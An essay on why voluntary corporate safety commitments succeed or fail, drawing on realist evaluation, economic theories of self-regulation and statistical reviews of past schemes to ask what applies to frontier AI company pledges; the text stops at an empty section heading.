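# Why voluntary technology safety commitments worked or failed, and what carries over to frontier AI

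## Voluntary safety commitments and how realist evaluation explains their results

A voluntary safety commitment is a public promise by a company to take a safety measure that no law requires. Companies often make such promises jointly, as members of a trade body or signatories of a common text. A commitment can be part of self-regulation, in which the companies in an industry set rules and apply them to themselves. It can also be part of co-regulation, in which companies and a government set or supervise the rules together. A company can also make a commitment on its own, outside either arrangement.

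DNA-synthesis companies make DNA from genetic sequences that customers send as computer files, then post the molecules to them. Some sequences come from dangerous viruses or code for toxins. In 2009 several of the larger firms formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed to screen both orders and customers, an almost pure case of self-regulation.

In May 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed a code of conduct with the European Commission, promising to review most valid reports of illegal hate speech within 24 hours. The Commission then organised regular checks on the companies, so the code is closer to co-regulation than to a purely voluntary commitment.

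In July 2023, seven American AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would, among other things, test their models before release. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which are policies on which AI capabilities trigger which safeguards. Some of these signatories are frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models. Governments helped shape both sets of commitments, but neither set included a penalty for breaking them.

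### Signing, adopting a policy, acting, and reducing harm

People who disagree about whether a commitment worked are often measuring different things. A DNA company signs a commitment when it joins a screening scheme. It adopts a policy when its managers write a screening procedure and assign someone to run it. It acts on the policy when an employee holds a suspicious order until the customer has explained it. Harm falls only if fewer dangerous sequences then reach people who would misuse them. Any of these steps can fail even if the earlier ones succeed. For example, a refused customer may order from a competitor, in which case the company has kept its promise without reducing harm.

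Pawson and Tilley (2004), in *Realist Evaluation*, a guide to the method, make a similar distinction for a scheme that gives out free smoke alarms. They suggest counting how many alarms households install properly and how many they still maintain later. An evaluator may learn more from those counts about how the scheme works, and for whom, than from long-term changes in fire deaths and injuries. In realist evaluation, all of these are outcomes. Westhorp (2014), in *Realist Impact Evaluation*, uses the word for short-, medium- and long-term changes, intended or not, in organisations as well as in people's lives.

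It is hard to measure whether safety commitments reduce harm. Attacks using synthetic pathogens are so rare that a year without one is almost no evidence that screening works, and the same is true of the catastrophes that AI safety frameworks address. The UK government's *Supplementary Guide* to realist evaluation, updated in July 2025, lists a lack of outcome data among the reasons to choose another method. Realist evaluation can therefore explain more about whether companies act on their promises than about whether doing so makes anyone safer.

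### Resources, reasoning and context

Ray Pawson and Nick Tilley, two British social scientists, first set out realist evaluation in their 1997 book *Realistic Evaluation*. They argue that a programme has an effect only through how people respond to what it offers. In their example, fluoride in the water supply improves the teeth of everyone who swallows it, while a campaign for brushing twice a day works only on people who notice the advice, accept it, remember it and don't then give in to sugar. Voluntary commitments are like the brushing campaign, because a signature has no effect on a DNA order or an AI model until somebody in the company decides to spend money or lose time because of it.

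In realist evaluation, a mechanism is the way a commitment changes the reasoning of the people who decide whether to honour it. Context means the circumstances that determine whether the mechanism operates, such as the number of firms in the industry or how visible a breach would be. Evaluators write context-mechanism-outcome statements, which are claims that a given mechanism produces a given outcome in a given context. They are more interested in where a scheme works, for whom and why than in whether it works on average.

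Researchers have trouble in practice telling a mechanism from a context. Dalkin, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2015), in *What's in a mechanism?*, ran into this while studying end-of-life care in 14 British GP practices, and they dealt with it by splitting the mechanism in two. A resource enters an existing context, the two together change people's reasoning, and the reasoning leads to the outcome:

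M (resource) + C → M (reasoning) = O

In Dalkin and colleagues' example, the resource was a register of patients who needed palliative care. Many care-home residents had illnesses that took an unpredictable course (the context). Staff became anxious about registering such patients (the reasoning), so the practices registered fewer of them (the outcome). Dalkin and colleagues also object to the usual view that a mechanism is either on or off, and compare reasoning to a dimmer switch. The comparison suits companies, where a promise can gradually have less effect on what the company does as the budget for keeping it shrinks.

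In *Can "realist" randomised controlled trials be genuinely realist?*, Van Belle, Wong and colleagues (2016) allow for mechanisms at the level of individuals, groups, organisations and whole societies. Within one company, the head of sales and the head of safety may draw opposite conclusions from the same pledge, and the pledge's effect then depends a good deal on which of them makes the final decision.

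Evaluators have used realist evaluation on companies before. The *Supplementary Guide* describes how a UK government department studied a scheme meant to bring new firms into part of the electricity market. One of the study's statements was roughly that organisations new to the energy market (context) would see the scheme as a low-risk place to build up a customer base (mechanism), which would lead to more capacity (outcome). The department could not run a randomised trial because there were few firms to study, they interacted in complicated ways, and it could not control which ones entered, all of which is also true of frontier AI.

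### One pledge made by two firms

Suppose two DNA-synthesis firms sign the same pledge to check every order against a list of dangerous sequences and investigate each match. Firm A sells mainly to drug companies and universities whose purchasing rules exclude suppliers that do not screen. Firm B sells to small laboratories that collect quotes online and choose the cheapest.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
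|---|---|---|
| Resource | A shared protocol and a place on a public list of firms that screen | The same |
| Context | Buyers demand screening | Buyers want only a low price |
| Reasoning of managers | Dropping the checks would lose us our largest accounts | Each investigation delays an order, and no customer will thank us for it |
| Likely outcome | Signs, writes a procedure, pays staff to run it and goes on paying | Signs, writes a procedure, then clears matches with hardly a look |

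The statement for Firm A is that where large buyers refuse suppliers that do not screen, a screening pledge leads managers to treat the checks as a cost of keeping customers, so they maintain them. Averaging the two firms' results would make the pledge look half effective, which would not describe either firm. Comparing their signatures or written policies would show no difference, because the firms differ only in how they handle a suspicious order.

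The statement might also be wrong. Perhaps Firm A's founders are biologists who would be ashamed not to screen, and the buyers have nothing to do with it. Pawson and Tilley test rival explanations by looking for evidence that would differ depending on which one is true. In their example, thefts fall after cameras go up in a car park. The cameras may be catching thieves or scaring them off, so the evaluator counts the arrests that the cameras led to and works out how much of the fall those arrests can explain. For Firm A, an evaluator could look at how strictly it screens orders from customers who have no screening rule. Looser checks on those orders would suggest that the buyers are the reason it screens. Equally strict checks would point to the founders, but only weakly, since a firm may use one procedure for everybody to keep things simple.

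### Candidate mechanisms and causes of failure

Buyers and founders' convictions are two of six mechanisms that might lead a company to keep a promise it could break:

- Government backstop: managers expect a law, in force or credibly threatened, to bite if the commitment fails.
- Reputational cost: they expect to lose custom, staff, investment or goodwill if others see them break the promise.
- Peer monitoring: other companies in the industry check on them and sometimes punish a breach.
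- Buyer and funder pressure: customers, insurers, investors or grant-givers make safety a condition of their money.
- Professional norms: the scientists and engineers who do the work regard the measure as part of doing it properly.
- Learning that later becomes law: companies discover by practice what is feasible, and legislators then require it.

Five causes of failure work against them:

- Free-riding: a company enjoys the benefit of a shared commitment and leaves the cost to others.
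- Adverse selection: poor performers join because membership improves their image.
- Competitive pressure: keeping the promise costs time or money that a rival is not spending.
- Vague wording: the text is so loose that a company can do very little and still claim to comply.
- Forestalling regulation: companies use the commitment to make a law less likely or weaker.

Pawson and Tilley defend comparing programs across fields on the ground that policymakers have relatively few ways of inducing change, so the same ideas recur. Their reasoning supports looking for the same few mechanisms in DNA orders, hate speech and AI models. They illustrate it with Pawson's review of five schemes that relied on bad publicity. These exposed easily stolen cars, households that had not paid a local tax, released sex offenders, hospitals with high death rates and factories that released toxic chemicals. The car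 theft index seems to have worked best. In 1992 the British Home Office classed seven ranges of cars as high risk, and Ford, which made six of them, quickly overhauled its security systems.

Pawson traced that success to five conditions. Ford had a reputation to protect, buyers could punish it by shopping elsewhere, and the press was eager to cover the story. Buyers could also switch easily to a rival model, as patients choosing a hospital cannot, and the Home Office had authority as a watchdog. The other schemes met only one or two of these conditions. This hypothesis is based on a single clear success, so it needs support from more cases. But the list of conditions can be applied to other industries, unlike the narrower finding that publicity works on car makers.

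### The missing counterfactual

Knowing what a commitment caused requires knowing what the company would have done without it. Nobody can observe that, and the usual ways of estimating it are poor.

One way to test a voluntary commitment is to compare companies that signed with companies that did not, but companies choose whether to sign. *Realist trials and the testing of context-mechanism-outcome configurations* (Bonell, Warren and colleagues, 2016) describes the same difficulty with an anti-bullying programme in English schools. If the researchers had compared schools that chose the programme with schools that did not, any gap might have come wholly or partly from earlier differences between the schools, and they could not have told whether it did. Similarly, a careful DNA company may readily sign a screening pledge because it already screens, so the pledge did not cause its later good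 conduct. Adverse selection, where companies with worse practices are more likely to sign, has the opposite effect and can make a useful pledge look worthless. If every large company signs, there are no large companies left to compare them with.

Comparing the same company before and after signing avoids some of this, but pledges tend to follow a scandal or the threat of a law, and either can change a company's conduct without a pledge.

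A small study of house builders, summarised by Pawson and Tilley, shows how hard such results can be to interpret. Thieves in one police district of Charlotte, North Carolina, were taking appliances from empty new houses. Researchers and police asked builders not to install plug-in appliances until the buyers moved in. Among the 12 builders who took part, losses of these appliances fell from 4.0 to 1.6 per 100 houses, while among 47 who did not, they fell from 4.1 to 1.8. Comparing the two groups suggests that the measure achieved next to nothing. Pawson and Tilley think that the benefit spread, because with less to steal in the district, thieves lost interest in all its building sites. Thefts rose slightly in the city's other police districts, which is consistent with their explanation but also with an unrelated change in that one district.

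Medical researchers get round the problem by assigning treatments at random, but realist evaluators disagree about whether they should do the same. Bonell and colleagues defend randomised trials as a way to test context-mechanism-outcome statements, while Van Belle and colleagues doubt that such trials can be properly realist. The dispute mostly has little practical bearing on voluntary commitments, because a company assigned to make a commitment would not be making it voluntarily. That leaves Pawson and Tilley's standard, that a mechanism should explain the whole pattern of results better than its rivals do. Evidence of how companies reasoned helps in applying this standard. A board minute recording that managers delayed a product because of a pledge is stronger evidence than any number of signatures, though companies seldom publish such records.

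### Can a context always be found to fit?

Critics can object that a method of this kind can explain any result, because an evaluator with enough circumstances to choose from can always find one afterwards that fits. If Firm A kept screening, for example, the evaluator would credit its demanding buyers. If it stopped, the same evaluator could say that the buyers were not demanding enough or that a price war had changed the context.

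Realist researchers come close to conceding this. Bonell and colleagues write that if their trial found no effect, they would not immediately conclude that their mechanisms do not exist, since the context might have left them inactive or other mechanisms might have cancelled them out. That response is reasonable once, but repeated without limit it protects any theory from any evidence. Common practices in the field add to the problem. Greenhalgh and Manzano (2021), in *Understanding 'context' in realist evaluation and synthesis*, examined 40 realist studies and found that only 18 defined context explicitly. Fletcher, Jamal and colleagues (2016), in *Realist complex intervention science*, complain that realist reviews often lack a protocol written in advance, which they consider necessary to limit bias.

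An explanation fitted to one case is only a hypothesis, and it becomes more credible if it also holds in cases that were not used to form it. Pawson and Tilley intend their statements to be tested this way. For example, evaluators can check the five conditions behind the car index against the next attempt at public shaming. Jamal, Fletcher and colleagues (2015), in *The three stages of building and testing mid-level theories*, planned to fix their statements about the anti-bullying programme before collecting the follow-up figures, because explanations written afterwards can be criticised as "data dredging". They also admitted that 20 schools using the programme were probably too few for a statistical test of which contexts mattered.

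There are fewer than 20 frontier AI companies, and the results of many older commitments are already public, so nobody can now predict those results blind. An evaluator can still form a hypothesis from one industry and test it on another, recording the context from sources that predate the result and saying beforehand what would count against the hypothesis. For example, if buyer pressure kept DNA companies screening, then AI companies whose large customers insist on safety testing should keep their testing promises better than those whose customers do not ask. If they do no better, the hypothesis has failed, and an evaluator who then discovers a new context has a new hypothesis to test on other cases.

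## Theories of why companies keep or break unenforceable promises

Economists and sociologists developed most of the theory of self-regulation before any AI company made a safety pledge, so evaluators can draw predictions from it that weren't influenced by how those pledges turned out. Their usual example is pollution, which is like unsafe technology because a careless company mostly harms other people.

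### Doing just enough to prevent a law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), by the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett, treats voluntary measures as part of a contest over legislation. In its model, firms first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. People who want a law then see those cuts and decide whether to campaign, which takes money and effort because they have to inform themselves, organise and lobby. If they campaign, the firms lobby against them, and the strictness of the law depends on how hard each side lobbies. If they don't, the public gets only the voluntary cuts.

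Firms make just enough cuts that campaigning for a law isn't worthwhile. Suppose a law would be worth 100 to the public and a successful campaign for it would cost 30. If firms do nothing, people campaign and end up 70 better off. If firms make cuts worth 70 to the public, a law would add only 30, which is what the campaign would cost, so people have no reason to campaign and firms have no reason to cut more. The firms have then provided 70 instead of 100 and saved the money they would have spent on lobbying.

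The public loses nothing in this example, because cuts of 70 without a campaign are worth as much as cuts of 100 minus the 30 a campaign would cost. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett set out conditions under which self-regulation leaves everyone at least as well off, counting what each side would have spent on influencing policy. The more a campaign would cost, the less firms have to offer to prevent it. If it cost 90, cuts worth only 10 would be enough. If it cost 5, firms would have to offer 95 and might prefer to risk legislation. But people who would have benefited from the law without helping to pay for the campaign are worse off under self-regulation.

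In the model, companies have already made the cuts when people decide whether to campaign. A factory that has installed cleaner equipment will probably keep using it. But a company that has promised to test its products can stop testing once legislators move on to other issues, and by then the campaigners may have disbanded. The model therefore applies better to one-time investments than to promises that cost companies money every year.

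To test the model, the three economists used American factories' reports of the toxic chemicals they release, and measured the threat of regulation by membership of conservation groups. They found that higher membership led firms to reduce their releases, as the model predicts. But members of conservation groups can also organise boycotts, bring lawsuits and protest at factory gates, so the test cannot separate the effect of threatened regulation from the effect of these other pressures.

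Some firms act early because they want a law. The Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* describes an Alcoa executive explaining why the aluminium company had decided to testify in favour of compulsory climate legislation. Alcoa had already cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 22.5 percent below their 1990 level, and it wanted any law that handed out emission permits to give credit for past cuts. A voluntary measure of this kind puts a company in a good position under the coming rules, so the company has more reason to act as legislation becomes more likely.

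### Reputation as a shared resource

After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American nuclear companies set up an institute to police their own safety. Its founding chairman later described the companies' position: "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." Barnett and King quote him in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008) to illustrate their theory that an industry's reputation is a commons, like a fishery. Many firms depend on that reputation, and any one of them can damage it.

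According to the theory, outsiders don't know how carefully a particular chemical plant is run, but they know that firms in the same industry use similar processes, so an accident at one plant makes them think worse of the others. Authorities may also punish a whole industry because they cannot identify the culprits. The US government, for example, charged all chemical producers a fee towards cleaning up the country's toxic waste dumps because it could not establish which firms had filled them. One older financial study that Barnett and King cite found that when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more on the stock market than the company making the recall.

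A shared reputation gives firms a reason to act together, but their joint efforts may have little to do with safety. Yue and Ingram, in *Industry Self-Regulation as a Solution to the Reputation Commons Problem*, point out that a fishery recovers only if people catch fewer fish, while an industry can restore its reputation by impressing outsiders. Firms can pool money for advertising, lobby together, or agree on what to tell the neighbours after an explosion, all of which can protect the industry's reputation without making any plant safer.

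The theory also explains why most industries have no code. Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* counted about seven environmental codes among the thousands of national trade associations in the United States. Several of the associations with codes represented commodity producers, such as chemical and oil companies, whose goods pass through other firms before reaching the public. People know the risks of these industries, seldom notice the benefits, and tend to think of the firms as a group. Drug companies also make chemicals, and a 1998 study attributed more than 100,000 American deaths a year to the side effects of medicines. Yet drug companies had no plans for a code, which Nash thinks is because patients experience the benefits directly.

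### Free riders and large firms

A better industry reputation helps every firm in the industry, including those that did nothing to earn it. Suppose a year of extra care costs a firm $10 million and improves the industry's reputation by an amount worth $30 million to all the firms combined. If they share this gain in proportion to their sales, a firm with a tenth of the market receives $3 million and would do better to leave the extra care to others. A firm with 40 percent receives $12 million, so it gains from taking care even if no other firm does. We should therefore expect collective promises to be easier to sustain in concentrated industries, and the largest firms to bear most of the cost.

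Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, distinguishes four types of company by whether they join a scheme and whether they do what it requires. Leaders do both, free riders do neither, and laggards join but make no real effort. Loners take the measures without joining, perhaps because they have their own way of managing risk or think the other members would embarrass them. A list of signatories therefore leaves out the loners and doesn't show which signatories are laggards.

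A voluntary scheme can survive free riders. Lenox cites a model in which some firms stay because they fear the scheme would collapse without them, as long as membership is less of a burden than the law or protests that would follow the collapse. Each of these firms would still rather leave while the others remain. A small firm whose departure nobody would notice doesn't have this reason to stay.

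### Clubs, labels and adverse selection

A voluntary scheme can discourage free-riding by reserving its benefit for members. Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), compare such schemes to clubs. Many members can share a club's good name without using it up, and the club can deny it to outsiders. A firm that took the same measures alone would pay the same costs but not get the club's label. In an analysis of about 3,700 American facilities, Potoski and Prakash found that joining ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, improved compliance with government regulations.

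*Green Clubs* (van 't Veld and Kotchen, 2010) describes a tradeoff that a club's sponsor faces in deciding how many firms to admit. A label loses some of its value as more firms carry it, but each firm left outside still benefits from the cleaner air or safer industry that members have paid for. A club run for its members' benefit may therefore admit fewer firms than the public would like.

Outsiders will reward a label only if they can learn something from it about the firms that carry it. Barnett and King use the economics of signalling to list the conditions for this. Membership must be a net loss for poor performers and a net gain for good ones. Somebody credible, usually an outside auditor, has to check compliance. Outsiders such as customers must also be able to reward or punish firms individually.

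A scheme without checks is prone to adverse selection. If a label is worth 6 to any firm that has it, a careful firm that needs to spend only 2 to meet the standard will join. A careless firm that would have to spend 12 will stay out if auditors visit, but if nobody inspects, it can fill in the forms for 1 and join. As customers discover that careless firms carry the label, its value may fall to 1.5. That is less than the careful firm spends but more than the careless firm does, so only the careless firm stays.

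Moral hazard is a separate problem, in which firms join in good faith but then take less care. Lenox explains that membership can work like insurance, because a company that has followed its industry's usual practices can argue in court that it was not negligent. Once it has that protection, it may invest less in safety. An evaluator could detect adverse selection by comparing members with non-members when the members join, but can detect moral hazard only by following the same firms for some years.

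Lenox's remedy for both problems is to monitor members and expel those that fail. But an association that depends on membership fees is reluctant to lose members, and a firm can resign before the others punish it. American antitrust law also stops competitors from jointly boycotting a firm, and fines may attract antitrust scrutiny. The largest penalty peers can impose is therefore often expulsion, which does little harm to a firm that gained little from membership.

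### Punishing peers and copying them

The New York Clearing House Association, founded in 1853, could impose a much heavier penalty. Its members were commercial banks that settled cheques and other payments with one another through it, and a bank that refused to help others in a crisis could lose access to the clearing house or its membership. The banks' shared reputation was unusually dangerous because depositors could not tell which banks were sound, and the failure of one could start a run on the rest. Yue and Ingram describe how the association made its members report their condition every week and could audit their books at any time.

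At first the banks pooled their reserves, so cautious banks supported reckless ones for nothing. From the 1870s, a bank in trouble instead borrowed certificates that it could use in place of cash for clearing. It paid the lending banks 6 to 10 percent interest, which rewarded them for being cautious. Yue and Ingram report that membership reduced a bank's failure rate by 56 percent, after allowing for differences between banks that joined and those that didn't. This is good evidence that competitors can discipline one another without a government.

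The circumstances were unusually favourable, though. While it regulated the market, the association had only 50 to 60 members, all of them local, and their managers knew how to value one another's assets. The members had cooperated on clearing before they tried to regulate. There was no central bank to do the job, and antitrust law did not yet prevent them from doing it. Even so, the association could not control competitors outside its membership, such as the trust companies. It refused to help them in the panic of 1907, which made the crisis considerably worse.

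Sociologists doubt that firms need such heavy punishments. Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued in 1983 that organisations facing uncertainty copy others they see as successful or legitimate. If nobody knows how much safety testing is enough, a manager can defend doing what a respected company does. Staff who trained together also carry shared ideas of good practice from one employer to the next. Eventually a company without the practice looks careless, and its managers may adopt it without working out the consequences of a breach.

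Lenox is sceptical, because informal pressure did not keep poor performers out of Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's safety and environmental programme. But this evidence comes from one programme and concerns who joined it more than copying in general. A more basic problem is that managers can copy only what they can see. Anyone can read a published policy, but few outsiders know how a company treats an awkward test result, so imitation may spread the policy much further than the conduct.

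Competition also makes firms suspicious of the peers they are supposed to imitate. After the discovery of a sweatshop in El Monte, California, in 1995, some clothing companies tried to form an alliance against sweatshops with their main competitors. Yue and Ingram write that these efforts failed because the competitors suspected the companies of trying yet again to gain an advantage over them.

### Large buyers and small suppliers

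Maurer (2017), in *Self-Governance in Science*, traces private rules to the market for a company's products. In his account, stable standards usually come from a few large buyers with many smaller suppliers. The suppliers have high fixed costs and earn little on each sale, so they need a steady volume of orders to survive. Losing a large buyer can put a supplier out of business, while the buyer can replace the supplier with only some inconvenience, so the buyer can demand safety measures as well as low prices.

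Buyers can make suppliers meet a safety standard even if some buyers don't insist on it. Suppose a supplier must sell 100 units a month to cover its fixed costs and the whole market buys 1,000. If buyers of 920 units insist on the standard, the others buy only 80, which is too few to keep even one substandard supplier in business. A supplier could run a second, cheaper production line for the other buyers, but duplicate facilities often cost more than applying the higher standard to everything.

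Tinned tuna is a simple example. In the 1980s newspapers reported that tuna fishermen were killing dolphins, and StarKist, the world's largest processor, announced it would buy only tuna that met its dolphin-safe standard. Its two main competitors followed almost immediately, and together the three had 84 percent of American sales. By 2007 fishing killed 3,000 dolphins a year, down from 80,000. American diplomacy and legislation helped, but industry practice does not seem to have changed after the World Trade Organization ruled against the official American standard in 2012.

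Maurer argues that large buyers care whether their suppliers follow the standard because these buyers avoid competing on price. When rival brands cost about the same, a shopper offended by one can switch to another without paying much more, so companies compete on quality and public image instead. Large buyers therefore have a reason to enforce the standard, since they risk losing customers if they keep a supplier that cheats. A trade association lacks this reason, and it loses a subscription when it expels a member for cheating.

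The risk of deliberate misuse may further strengthen the buyers' position. The risk of ordinary accidents rises roughly with the amount a company sells, but a terrorist needs to obtain a dangerous DNA sequence only once, so a supplier takes on much of the misuse risk as soon as it starts selling. That risk acts like a fixed cost, which makes the supplier even more dependent on large orders.

The theory also explains failures. In 1999 the retailer Home Depot said it intended in the long term to stock only wood from suppliers that followed strict forestry rules, and other home-improvement chains soon did the same. House builders, who compete in a more crowded market, kept buying the cheapest wood. But Maurer built the theory largely from well-studied schemes, and researchers have more reason to study schemes that achieved something. Large buyers may have been just as common in industries where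 no standard ever appeared.

In *Industry Self-Governance and National Security*, he and Sebastian von Engelhardt modelled companies whose products can be used to make weapons. They found that fear of a disaster provoking excessive regulation is no substitute for making suppliers fully liable for the harm, and makes matters worse. Private rules come close to the best possible ones when buyers have strong market power. The apparent conflict with Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's model arises because the two models involve different threats. In the earlier model, a firm can avert legislation by behaving well now, while in the later one, legislation follows a disaster, which may occur at another company.

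### An illustrative inequality

The following inequality is only a summary of these theories, and none of the authors uses it. A firm keeps its promise when

c < d(r + s) + kL

Here c is the cost of keeping the promise and d is the chance that others see a breach. If they do, the firm suffers reputational damage r and a sanction s from its peers. The breach also raises the chance of a law by k, and that law would cost the firm L.

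Take a firm with c = 10, d = 0.2, r = 20, s = 0, k = 0.05 and L = 200. The expected reputational loss is 0.2 × 20 = 4, and the expected cost of provoking a law is 0.05 × 200 = 10. The right side comes to 14, so the firm keeps its promise. The other cases change one or two numbers at a time:

| Case | c | d(r + s) | kL | Right side | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law threatened, breach hard to see | 10 | 4 | 10 | 14 | Kept |
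| No threat of a law | 10 | 4 | 0 | 4 | Broken |
| No threat of a law, but d = 0.6 | 10 | 12 | 0 | 12 | Kept |
| First case, but a rival refuses to join | 15 | 4 | 10 | 14 | Broken |
| Third case, but a rival refuses to join | 15 | 12 | 0 | 12 | Broken |
| Law threatened, d = 0.6, and a rival refuses | 15 | 12 | 10 | 22 | Kept |

In this example, making breaches easier to see can replace the threat of a law, but only while every important competitor takes part. If all of them spend a month testing each product, nobody loses customers by testing. A rival that refuses can start selling a month earlier and take some of the others' business, which is why c rises from 10 to 15 in the last three rows. Once one firm stops testing for this reason, the firms still testing compete with another early seller, and their costs rise again. Companies racing to release AI models face the same problem.

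Free-riding enters the inequality through k. Consider a firm a tenth the size of the first, with c = 1, r = 2 and L = 20. Its breaches attract less political attention, so let k be 0.005. With d still at 0.2 and no peer sanction, the right side is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. This is less than c, so the firm breaks the promise that its larger competitor keeps. A law would hurt the smaller firm as much in proportion to its size, but the firm's own conduct has little effect on whether one is passed.

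Legislators also bring k to zero if they will never pass a law, since a breach cannot provoke one, or if they will pass it whatever companies do, since keeping the promise cannot prevent it. The threat of a law works best when its passage depends on how companies behave.

Nobody can measure most of these quantities, and they are not independent. A breach is more likely to lead to a law if more people see it, so raising d would usually raise k. A large buyer that audits its suppliers increases both d and r. Professional norms fit the model badly, because an engineer who regards a test as part of the job may never weigh its cost against anything.

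### Predictions that would separate the theories

Several of these theories predict that companies will behave well under pressure, so good behaviour alone cannot decide between them. They differ about what happens in particular circumstances:

- Suppose the threat of a law fades. If companies were only trying to prevent it, they should cut back on measures that cost money every year. If large buyers or professional norms were responsible, little should change.
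- A law that becomes certain removes the motive to prevent it, so voluntary effort should fall. Companies that hope to influence the details or get credit for early action, as Alcoa did, should instead do more.
- When outsiders get better information about individual firms, reputational cost should improve conduct. But careful firms would then have less need of a joint scheme, since they could stand out alone. Shared-reputation theory therefore allows a scheme to lose members while the industry becomes safer.
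- An accident can show what a scheme does for its members. Barnett and King reason that if it reassures the public about them, an accident at a member firm should do less harm to the rest of the industry. If it works as a label, members should suffer less than non-members when some other firm has the accident.
- Club theory predicts that careful firms will join schemes that inspect and expel members, while careless firms will prefer schemes that do neither. If firms mainly copy respected peers, enforcement should matter less than which companies joined first.
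- Suppliers to a few powerful buyers should keep their promises better than suppliers to many small ones, if Maurer is right. Professional norms would produce no such difference between firms whose staff have the same training.
- A company that fears only exposure should take less care when it believes that nobody is watching. One whose staff believe in the measure should not.

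## Statistical studies of past voluntary schemes

Statistical studies of older schemes can test some of these predictions. Some researchers score dozens of schemes and look for features the better ones share. Others compare the members of a single scheme with similar companies that never joined. Scoring many schemes covers more industries, but comparing companies within one industry gives better evidence of what a promise caused.

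### Scores for 161 schemes

In 2015 the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds, a British conservation charity, published *Using regulation as a last resort?*, which it described as the largest assessment of voluntary schemes to date. McCarthy and Morling, who wrote the report, searched the web for schemes and found enough information to score 161. About two-thirds of these dealt with environmental problems such as waste and pollution, and the rest with matters such as advertising, labelling, and health and safety.

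A scheme could score low, medium or high (0, 0.5 or 1) on each of three dimensions:

| Dimension | Meaning of a low score | Schemes with enough information to score | Low scores among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target achievement | The scheme met half its targets or fewer | 91% | 64% |
| Target ambition | The targets asked for no more than business as usual, or too little to meet the policy aim | 30% | 78% |
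| Uptake | Half the relevant firms or fewer took part | 52% | 57% |

McCarthy and Morling multiplied the scores, so a zero on any dimension gave a scheme zero overall. They reasoned that a weakness on one dimension limits the whole scheme. Suppose half the firms in an industry join a scheme to cut a pollutant by 20 percent, and four-fifths of those members make the cut while the rest do nothing. The industry's pollution falls by only 8 percent, even though most members kept their promise.

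Eighty-two percent of the schemes scored low on at least one dimension. The true figure is probably higher, because McCarthy and Morling could score only 16 percent of the schemes (about 26) on all three dimensions, and only one of those had no low scores.

A scheme with a low score may still have achieved something. If 45 percent of firms joined and each cut its pollution by a fifth, the industry's total would fall by 9 percent, but the scheme would score zero for uptake.

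High compliance can be just as misleading. Large food and drink companies promised to market their products responsibly to children, and monitors hired by the companies' own alliance found more than 90 percent compliance. Yet children saw only slightly less advertising for unhealthy products. Many companies had not joined, and the pledges typically counted a programme as children's television only if under-12s made up at least 35 to 50 percent of its audience.

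The RSPB favours environmental regulation, and the report concludes that the British government's principle of regulating only as a last resort is hard to justify. The charity's preference could most easily have affected the scores for ambition, which depend on judging what a policy requires, because the scores for achievement and uptake mostly come from counts. McCarthy and Morling also accepted some companies' own reports of their results, which probably made schemes look better than they were.

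### Schemes with a government behind them

McCarthy and Morling recorded whether each scheme had backing from laws, financial incentives or a credible threat of regulation. Among schemes with such backing, 34 percent (roughly 21 of 63) scored medium or high on every dimension for which there was information, compared with 8 percent of the others (roughly 8 of 98).

This is the best statistical evidence across industries that a government backstop matters, but it has serious weaknesses. The 98 other schemes include some for which McCarthy and Morling found no information about government backing. If evaluators write longer reports about successful schemes, those reports are more likely to mention a threatened law, and the difference in success between the two groups will look larger than it is. McCarthy and Morling call the result indicative only.

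A law that supports a scheme can also produce the result by itself. A company may cut its packaging because of a tax, even though the cut is credited to the voluntary agreement. McCarthy and Morling did not try to separate the effects of laws from those of schemes, and for most schemes they could not attribute any improvement to the scheme.

Schemes backed only by a threat of legislation did about as well as those backed by actual laws or incentives, with average scores of 0.40 and 0.41. The rest averaged 0.17. If existing laws alone explained the higher scores, schemes backed only by a threat should have scored worse. So the result fits the idea that companies keep their promises in order to avoid legislation, although officials may also make threats mainly where they expect companies to be able to comply.

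Schemes with some government involvement in their design also scored higher on average than purely industry-led ones (0.31 versus 0.16), but the difference was not statistically significant among the British schemes.

In *Voluntary agreements between government and business*, Bryden and colleagues reviewed 47 studies of 36 agreements, reading the evaluations instead of scoring them. They tentatively reached a similar conclusion, that agreements are most likely to work if they have substantial penalties for non-compliance, or credible monitoring with publicity. Some of the most effective agreements were hardly voluntary, because companies that stayed out or missed their targets faced large financial losses. The review did not assess the quality of the studies, so a weak evaluation could count as much as a strong one.

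The individual cases in the review show how promises fail. Local industrial associations in Italy signed an environmental agreement on behalf of their members, but only 22 percent of those businesses had heard of it, so no threat or reward tied to it could influence the managers of the rest. In Britain, drinks companies agreed that half of alcohol labels would carry health information, but only 15 percent did, mainly because some major producers stayed out. South African tobacco companies kept their agreement to stop advertising on television, but then advertised much more on radio. This could have increased the harm, because radio reached more people.

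### Food pledges that replaced laws

*A realist review of voluntary actions by the food and beverage industry* (Erzse, Karim and colleagues, 2022) examines 20 such actions in low- and middle-income countries and reports no evidence that they protected public health. Companies often announced them when a government was trying to introduce regulations, and some governments then settled for weaker measures or accepted a voluntary pledge instead of a law.

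This finding supports the idea that forestalling regulation is a cause of failure, and it raises the possibility that a pledge does more harm than having none. Whether it does depends on what governments would otherwise have done, and some of the proposed laws might have failed anyway. Vague wording also partly explains the lack of evidence for benefits, since evaluators cannot easily check a promise that doesn't say what the company will do.

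In Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's model, companies can prevent a law cheaply if campaigning for one is expensive. Campaigning may often be expensive in poorer countries, so the results might not apply to countries with well-funded health charities. But some research from richer countries is also discouraging. *Benchmarking the nutrition-related commitments and practices of major Belgian food companies* cites a British study of the ten largest food and drink manufacturers, whose voluntary reformulation policies between 2015 and 2018 barely changed the nutritional quality of what they sold. It also cites a Canadian study in which companies with stronger reformulation commitments did not sell healthier products.

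### Why Responsible Care is the best-measured scheme

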